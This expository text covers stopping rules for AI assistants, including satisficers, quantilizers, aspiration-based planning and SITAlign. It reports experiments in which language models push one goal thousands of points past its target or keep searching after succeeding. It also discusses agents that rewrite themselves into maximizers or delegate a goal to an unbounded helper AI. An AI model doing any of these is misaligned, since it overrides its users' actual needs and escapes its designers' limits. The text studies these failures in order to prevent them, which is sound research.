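
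## Building an AI agent that stops at a target

The assistants in the examples so far have stopped when they should. Real systems need a design that makes them stop, and capping the objective, the obvious approach, often doesn't work.

### Why a cap is not a stopping point

Suppose Celia's assistant gets a reward of 1 if her income score is at least 50 at the end of the year, and 0 otherwise. It gets nothing extra for raising her score from 90 to 91. But the outcome is uncertain, so an assistant that maximizes its expected reward maximizes the *probability* that she ends the year with at least 50. Raising that probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009 to the expected reward, so the assistant will keep working to raise it if effort carries no penalty and it has no other goal.

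The table shows the results if Celia's final score is normally distributed around the level the assistant aims for, with a standard deviation of 10.

| Probability of ending at 50 or more | Level to aim for | Reward added since the row above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 73.3 | |
| 0.999 | 80.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.9999 | 87.2 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99999 | 92.6 | 0.00009 |

The threshold is 50, but the assistant ends up aiming for 93, and the target in the next row would be even higher. Replacing the all-or-nothing reward with the capped line doesn't help, because there is always some chance that Celia will end up below 50, so an extra point always has some value.

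Penalizing the assistant for effort does make it stop. If the penalty is 0.001 per point, the assistant stops when it is aiming for about 77. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, it stops at about 85. The designer has then set both a threshold of 50 and an effort penalty, and the penalty largely determines where the assistant stops.

A better method is to specify how much certainty is enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) describes an earlier learning rule, UCL, that stops exploring once its chosen option meets the target with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\delta=0.01$, an assistant built on this idea would aim for about 73 and then stop searching. It would treat a 0.999 probability of meeting the target as no better than 0.99.

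The designer still has to choose $\delta$, and the right choice depends on the period it covers. If Celia runs an independent 1 percent risk of falling below the threshold each year for 30 years, she has a 26 percent chance of falling below it at least once. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance is 3 percent. Raising the yearly probability of meeting the threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 can therefore be well worth some effort.

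### Topping up and guarding against loss

For income, a designer can avoid much of this by having the assistant respond to losses after they happen. A thermostat similarly turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when the room is warm enough, but does nothing to make cold nights less likely. Bruno's assistant could start work when his income score falls below 50 and stop when it reaches 53. The gap keeps the assistant from switching on and off with every small change in his pay.

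Security is harder because it is protection against future loss. Ada's assistant has to arrange insurance before her flat floods. But no amount of insurance or savings removes the risk entirely, so Widerquist's argument about rare diseases and accidents applies to one person as well as to a society.

A security threshold therefore needs an acceptable risk and a period, such as a 5 percent chance of falling into poverty within a year. Once Ada's risk is that low, her assistant can stop adding protection and maintain what she has. It would renew her insurance and rebuild her savings after a boiler repair, but it wouldn't buy a second policy or double her savings.

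Maintenance can easily turn into accumulation. If the agent is told to make sure Ada never falls below 50, a reserve of a million dollars works very well, and two million works slightly better. The designer can prevent this by capping the reserve, for example at six months of Ada's usual spending. Some growth should still count as maintenance, since a fixed number of dollars loses value as prices rise.

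### Satisficers and quantilizers

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s as an account of how people decide with limited time and information. Shinriki and colleagues give the example of someone who stops looking for an apartment after finding one that is good enough. Simon's rule determines when to stop searching but doesn't require the chosen option to be modest. This rarely matters for a person, because the first acceptable apartment is usually an ordinary one.

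In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a powerful AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. A sensible agent would never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it would keep making paperclips to reduce the chance that it had failed. Bostrom also considered an agent that accepts any plan with, say, a 95 percent chance of success. Such an agent could choose a modest plan, but the rule also allows extreme plans and gives the agent no reason to prefer the modest one.

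Stuart Armstrong made a related argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His example is an agent whose utility equals the number of paperclips and whose target is an expected utility of 9. It meets this target once it is 90 percent sure of having made ten ($0.9\times 10=9$), so it avoids the endless recounting that a maximizer with a capped utility might do. But if the agent can rewrite its own code, it has no reason to object to becoming a maximizer. This is an easy way to meet the target, because a maximizer does at least as well by the same measure as a satisficer in the same position.

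The argument shows that satisficing doesn't prevent an agent from rewriting itself as a maximizer, though a satisficer won't necessarily do so, since leaving its code alone may also meet the target. For a personal assistant, delegation is a more immediate worry than self-modification. Celia's assistant might hand the job of protecting her income to another AI service, which then pursues it without limit while the assistant itself does nothing. The stopping rule therefore has to cover everything the assistant starts, and any penalty for effort has to include the effort of its helpers.

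Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to rule out extreme plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem with an agent that tries to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution $\gamma$, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of behaving, such as what human advisers do. It ranks the actions by utility and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$:

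$$p(a)=\begin{cases}\gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. For any cost $c(a)\ge 0$ that the utility function leaves out, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_p[c]=\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)\le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

Suppose one in a thousand of the plans human advisers use would cost the client $50,000 that an income score doesn't count, so the average hidden cost is $50. With $q=0.1$, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most $500. If the bad plan has the highest score, a maximizer picks it every time and the client loses $50,000.

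The post *When to use quantilization* explains why this is an efficient compromise. If a designer limits how much more likely any action may become than it is under the base distribution, quantilizing gets the most utility possible within that limit. With $q=1$ the agent imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it approaches a maximizer.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and it weakens when an agent quantilizes one decision at a time. With $q=0.1$, a particular sequence of ten actions could become up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. Drawing a whole plan at once avoids this but requires a base distribution over whole plans.

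A quantilizer also has no stopping point. If human advisers keep growing their clients' money, it will keep growing Celia's too, slightly better than most of them would. Capping the score at 50 helps somewhat. The quantilizer would still favour plans that make her a little safer, but it would choose them from the things advisers ordinarily do.

### Planning to land inside a range

Another approach gives the agent a target range instead of a quantity to maximize. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) presents an algorithm for this. The agent tracks one or more metrics, and the user specifies an *aspiration set*, the acceptable combinations of expected totals for those metrics. For example, the instruction to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each allows any mix of ten apples and oranges that costs no more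 than ten euros in total.

The algorithm needs a model of the environment with finitely many states and known probabilities, in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. Before acting, it prepares as follows:

1. It finds a few reference policies, which are complete plans for what to do in every state. With $d$ metrics it needs $d+1$ of them. With one metric, they are the policy that makes the expected total as low as possible and the one that makes it as high as possible.
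2. Working backwards from the final states, it calculates what each reference policy would achieve from every state and after every action. Mixtures of these policies give a range of expected totals that the agent knows it can reach.

It then repeats four steps until it reaches a final state:

1. It picks one candidate action freely, by any criterion the designer likes, and others that lead towards each of the reference policies' totals.
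2. For each candidate, it shifts the current target until it fits inside the range reachable after that action, and shrinks it if necessary.
3. It chooses probabilities for the candidates so that the shifted targets average out to somewhere within the current target. The free candidate gets as much probability as possible.
4. It draws an action, carries it out, observes what happens, and works out a new target for the new state.

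Bruno's income score is 48, two points below the threshold. Suppose his assistant's target is an expected gain of 2 to 4 points this year. The ranges below are invented.

| First action | Expected gains reachable afterwards |
|---|---:|
| Leave things alone for now | 0 to 3 |
| Ask for a modest raise | 1 to 8 |
| Apply for a much better-paid job | 5 to 20 |

If the free candidate is the modest raise, its range already contains the target, so the assistant asks for the raise. If the free candidate is the new job, the assistant has to raise the target for that action to 5–7. To compensate, it also considers leaving things alone and lowers the target for that option to 1–3. If it applies for the job with a one-in-four chance and leaves things alone with a three-in-four chance, the shifted targets average exactly 2–4, the original target.

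Few people would want an assistant to choose their career at random. Dima and colleagues suggest using the free choice to prefer actions that keep the variance of the result low, stay close to a default policy, or avoid states from which the agent could cause a lot of disorder. They advise having the agent still choose at random, but with better-scoring actions more likely, because maximizing any of these criteria could bring back the problem the algorithm is meant to avoid.

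The guarantee covers *expected* totals, which is a problem for a stopping rule. Suppose the assistant asks for the modest raise, which has a 50 percent chance of bringing in 2 points at once, and could gain another 0 to 7 points later whatever the employer says. The algorithm's standard way of passing on the target gives the assistant a new target of 1 to 3 more points in either case. If the employer agrees, Bruno is at 50 and has enough, but the assistant keeps looking for more. If the employer refuses, the assistant may settle for an expected gain of 1 point, which leaves him short. The expected total across both cases is still between 2 and 4 points, as guaranteed.

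The general scheme allows better ways to pass on the target. The assistant could aim for 0 to 1 further points after a yes and 2 to 4 after a no, for an average of 2 to 3.5. A designer who wants Bruno's assistant to stop at 50 would have to build in a rule like this, because the guarantee alone doesn't require it.

Dima and colleagues also show how to set targets for the probability of an event. The designer could specify that Bruno should have at least a 95 percent chance of ending the year at 50 or more, which makes the acceptable range 95 to 100 percent. An assistant that has already given Bruno a 99 percent chance gains nothing by raising it to 99.9 percent, so this solves the problem with the capped reward.

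An upper limit on a user's total would be riskier. The algorithm corrects totals that are too high as well as too low, so Celia's assistant could cancel her pay rise to bring her total down. Bradley's objection to satisficing would then apply again. To avoid this, the metric should count only the gains that the assistant's own actions cause.

The algorithm's computing time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, but a person's working life has a huge number of these transitions, and nobody knows their probabilities. Dima and colleagues think reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, could estimate what the algorithm needs. Their early experiments with a single metric support this.

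### Minimums alongside a maximum

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to the text a language model produces. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one quality of a response, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set minimums.

The team first tested whether a minimum score makes sense for harmlessness. They had a small model, Zephyr-7B, answer prompts from a safety dataset, and used a second model to score the answers from −36 to 0. GPT-4 then classified more than 90 percent of the answers that scored −12 or higher as harmless, so the team argued that raising scores much beyond −12 was often unnecessary. Some of those answers were still harmful, and whether that is acceptable depends on what they contained.

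SITAlign works while the model is writing and doesn't retrain it. At each step, the system considers several possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and samples ways the response might continue, to estimate how each token would affect the final scores. It then chooses the next token $z$ with probability

$$\pi(z)\propto \pi_0(z)\exp\left[\frac{1}{\beta}\left(Q_1(z)+\sum_{i\ge 2}\lambda_i Q_i(z)\right)\right]$$

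where $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities, $Q_1$ is the expected score on the main quality, and the other $Q_i$ are the expected scores on the qualities with minimums. A small $\beta$ lets the system depart further from the original model. The weights $\lambda_i$ put pressure on any quality in danger of missing its minimum. If a quality clears its minimum with room to spare, its weight is zero, and the system makes no further effort to improve it.

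SITAlign beat the leading method for combining several objectives by 22.3 percent on helpfulness when helpfulness was the main quality and harmlessness had a minimum, measured by how often GPT-4 judged a response to be at least as good as the alternative. The advantage was about 10 percent when the minimum was for humour instead.

The zero weight is a stopping rule for the qualities with minimums. Income could be treated the same way, so that an assistant secured an income of 50 for its user and then gave income no further weight. But SITAlign always has something left to maximize. If the main objective were the user's free time, the assistant would never stop trying to increase it. O'Neill and colleagues want thresholds for every objective, which would remove this problem, but the assistant would then need another way to choose among the acceptable options.

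The designs stop in different senses.

| Design | What happens once the user has enough | Does it stop adding means? |
|---|---|---|
| Capped maximizer | It keeps making a shortfall less likely | Only when effort outweighs the gain |
| Satisficer | It stops looking for a better plan | Only if the plan it chose is modest |
| Quantilizer | It keeps choosing good but fairly ordinary plans | No |
| Aspiration-based agent | It keeps expected totals within the range | Only if the designer passes on the target suitably |
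| SITAlign, with income as a minimum | It gives income no weight and maximizes something else | Yes, for income |
| Thermostat-style rule | It waits until the user falls below the threshold | Yes, until there is a loss |

The thermostat-style rule is the simplest and the closest to what defenders of a stopping rule have in mind. It is also the weakest at preventing losses, so it suits income better than security.

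### Targets that are out of reach

A satisficing agent may also fail to stop because its target is impossible. Shinriki and colleagues study an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown rewards. It gives option $i$ the value

$$I_i=\rho_i(\bar r_i-S)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of past choices that went to that option, $\bar r_i$ its average reward so far, and $S$ the target. The agent always picks the option with the highest value.

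Suppose the target is 0.6. The agent has chosen option A 80 percent of the time, for an average reward of 0.7, and option B 20 percent of the time, for an average of 0.3. A's value is 0.08 and B's is −0.06, so the agent stays with A. If A's average were only 0.5, its value would be −0.08, and the agent would switch to B, even though B's average reward is lower. When every option's average is below the target, the rule favours options the agent has tried less often.

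This is sensible if some option can reach the target, but if none can, the agent never settles. In simulations with eight options whose chances of a reward varied between 0 and 1, the researchers set the target at 1, which none could be expected to meet. The agent's losses, compared with always choosing the best option, kept growing at a steady rate. A version that lowered its target based on the evidence lost much less.

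An assistant could face the same situation with Ada. If no job in her area would bring her income to 50, it might keep moving her to a new plan before any of them could work. Lowering its working target to 40 would help her more. But the designer should keep the original threshold on record, or the assistant would eventually classify her as having enough because she had few opportunities. A shared fund that deleted her shortfall this way would also stop looking for help that only it could provide.

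### Language models asked to hold a level

Many AI assistants are language models that follow written instructions and have no explicit objective or planning algorithm. To find out whether they stop at a target, we have to look at how they behave.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, which they revised in 2026, tested this with four simple simulations. They ran each one ten times with each of two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, for 100 steps per run. At every step, the model saw the current numbers, its rewards and the full history, and replied with only a number or a pair of numbers. The tasks were:

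- Holding one level near a target. The model could add to the level but not reduce it, and random changes of between −5 and +3 moved it at each step. Deviations of up to 10 carried no penalty.
- Holding two such levels, each independent of the other.
- Harvesting a resource that regrows faster if more of it is left.
- Dividing up to ten units per step between two goals, each with diminishing returns.

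Both models mostly held one level. They added to it when it was too low and waited when it was too high, as a stopping rule requires.

With two levels to control, both models sometimes pushed one level far beyond its target, often after a long period of good control. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for 41 steps, then began adding to the second at almost every step, and that level finished 227 above target. In another run, it added larger and larger amounts until one level was almost 11,000 above target. At step 99 of that run, it earned 325 points for adding 325 units, while the penalty formula gives a loss of about 110,000. The model could see both figures, so a misleading reward doesn't explain the behaviour.

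In one run of the task with two goals, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into one goal at every step from the eleventh on, and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved the results but didn't prevent every failure. The errors in the harvesting task were milder, with GPT-4o mini taking too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku taking too much.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose published selected runs and described the patterns, but they didn't report overall failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that averages would hide the pattern because failures start at different steps and affect different goals. That is a good reason to show individual runs, but it doesn't rule out counting the failed runs as well. They also report that some runs succeeded to the end and that models usually didn't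 recover once they went wrong.

They suggest that a model may copy its own recent actions instead of responding to the current numbers, or fall back on maximizing when uncertain. Training that simply adds up different rewards may also lead it to pursue one goal at the expense of the others. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

Both models are small and date from 2024, and current models are far more capable. The set-up may also have made failure more likely. The models had to answer with bare numbers, so they couldn't reason in writing, and their instructions told them to "optimise for the best rewards" without saying plainly that too much was bad. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a current assistant would overshoot. They do show that a model can control one level but fail when it has to control two, which matters for Ada, who needs enough of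 three goods. They also show that a short test can miss the problem, so an assistant that behaves well for a week might still drift over several months.

*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a different kind of stopping. The models had to choose a setting for a physics simulation, such as the fineness of its grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate result but takes more computing. In one version, a model could make up to ten attempts, was told after each whether the result was accurate enough, and could stop at any time.

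When allowed several attempts, the five models succeeded on 66 to 81 percent of tasks, but they typically used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computing as a plain step-by-step search. Experts who read the models' reasoning found that some reached an adequate answer and then kept looking for the best one, even though they had been told that every attempt added to the computing used. Others chose far finer settings than an easy task needed. In some cases, a model made the opposite mistake and accepted an apparently perfect result that it should have questioned.

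Cao and colleagues don't say how common each pattern was, and the extra computing includes failed attempts as well as unnecessary ones. The task's wording may also have contributed. It asked for the "optimal parameter" as well as an accurate result with little computing, so a model that kept searching after its first success was following part of its instructions. A designer therefore needs to tell an assistant that the goal is a good enough result, without also asking for the best one.

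Assisting a person differs from both kinds of test. In the simulations, too much was harmful and the model received a penalty immediately. Extra income usually does the user no obvious harm, so an assistant that overshoots may get no signal of the mistake, and its user may even thank it. The mistakes are also less dramatic, because an assistant that repeats itself would not increase a user's salary on the scale of the 11,000-point rise in the tests.

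A designer can enforce the target with ordinary code instead of relying on the model to stop. A few lines could compare Bruno's score with the threshold and switch off the assistant's ability to send job applications until he asked for more. An error in the score could still make the assistant stop too early or too late, but the code would apply the threshold the same way after 41 steps as it did at the start.

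### Goodhart's law as a reason to stop early

The designs so far assume that means are worth having up to the threshold and that the system measures them properly. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A system that scores Ada's security by her savings might start by cancelling subscriptions she has forgotten about. If it keeps going, it might cut her heating and then her dental care. Her score would rise throughout, but at some point she would become less secure.

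Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate that point in advance. They write the measured objective as $M$, the true goal as $G$ and the gap between them as $\xi=M-G$. Drawing on mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, they ask what happens to the true goal when a system selects ever more strictly for a high $M$. The answer depends mainly on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the gap:

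- If very large values of $G$ are more common than very large gaps, further optimization keeps helping. They call this the benign case.
- As very large gaps become relatively more common, the link between $M$ and $G$ fades towards zero. Further optimization is then useless, which is the weak case.
- In the strong case, the link becomes negative and further optimization does harm, sometimes without limit.

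A designer can't tell which case applies without knowing how the gap behaves at the extremes. But the gap is the part of the goal that the designer failed to express, so the designer has no formula to examine. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need to limit optimization. Developers could stop training early to leave a safety margin, or restrict what the model can represent.

Their argument is about training general-purpose AI systems, and their main fear is irreversibly losing control of one. The mathematical results cover particular families of probability distributions, so the claim that the strong case is a plausible default is a judgment. An assistant that raises one person's income is also much easier to correct. Ada would notice the cold and could tell it to turn the heating back on. Even if nobody can predict where the harm begins, people can often detect it in time if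 the assistant moves slowly and its steps are reversible.

The argument gives a reason to stop somewhere, but not specifically at the sufficiency threshold. If nobody knows where the measure breaks down, it might break down before Ada has enough, and a system that stops at 50 would then have gone too far. A developer also can't know how large a safety margin to leave without some idea of where the measure breaks down.

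A threshold can keep the system in a range where the security score is easier to check. Millions of people live on incomes near any plausible threshold, so researchers can test whether those with higher scores cope better with illness or the loss of a job. Far fewer people live at the extremes, so there is less evidence there. The score is therefore safer to rely on around 50 than around 5,000, as long as the system raises it by the same ordinary means that people use.

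That condition is important because a cap on the outcome doesn't limit how hard a system optimizes. Maier and colleagues represent stronger optimization by keeping a smaller top fraction of candidates, ranked by score, as a quantilizer does when its $q$ shrinks. An assistant might have Ada safely at 50 and still search a billion plans for one that raises her chance of staying there from 0.999 to 0.9999. The plan it picks may well be one whose score is badly wrong, so the designer has to limit how widely the assistant searches as well as how much it adds.
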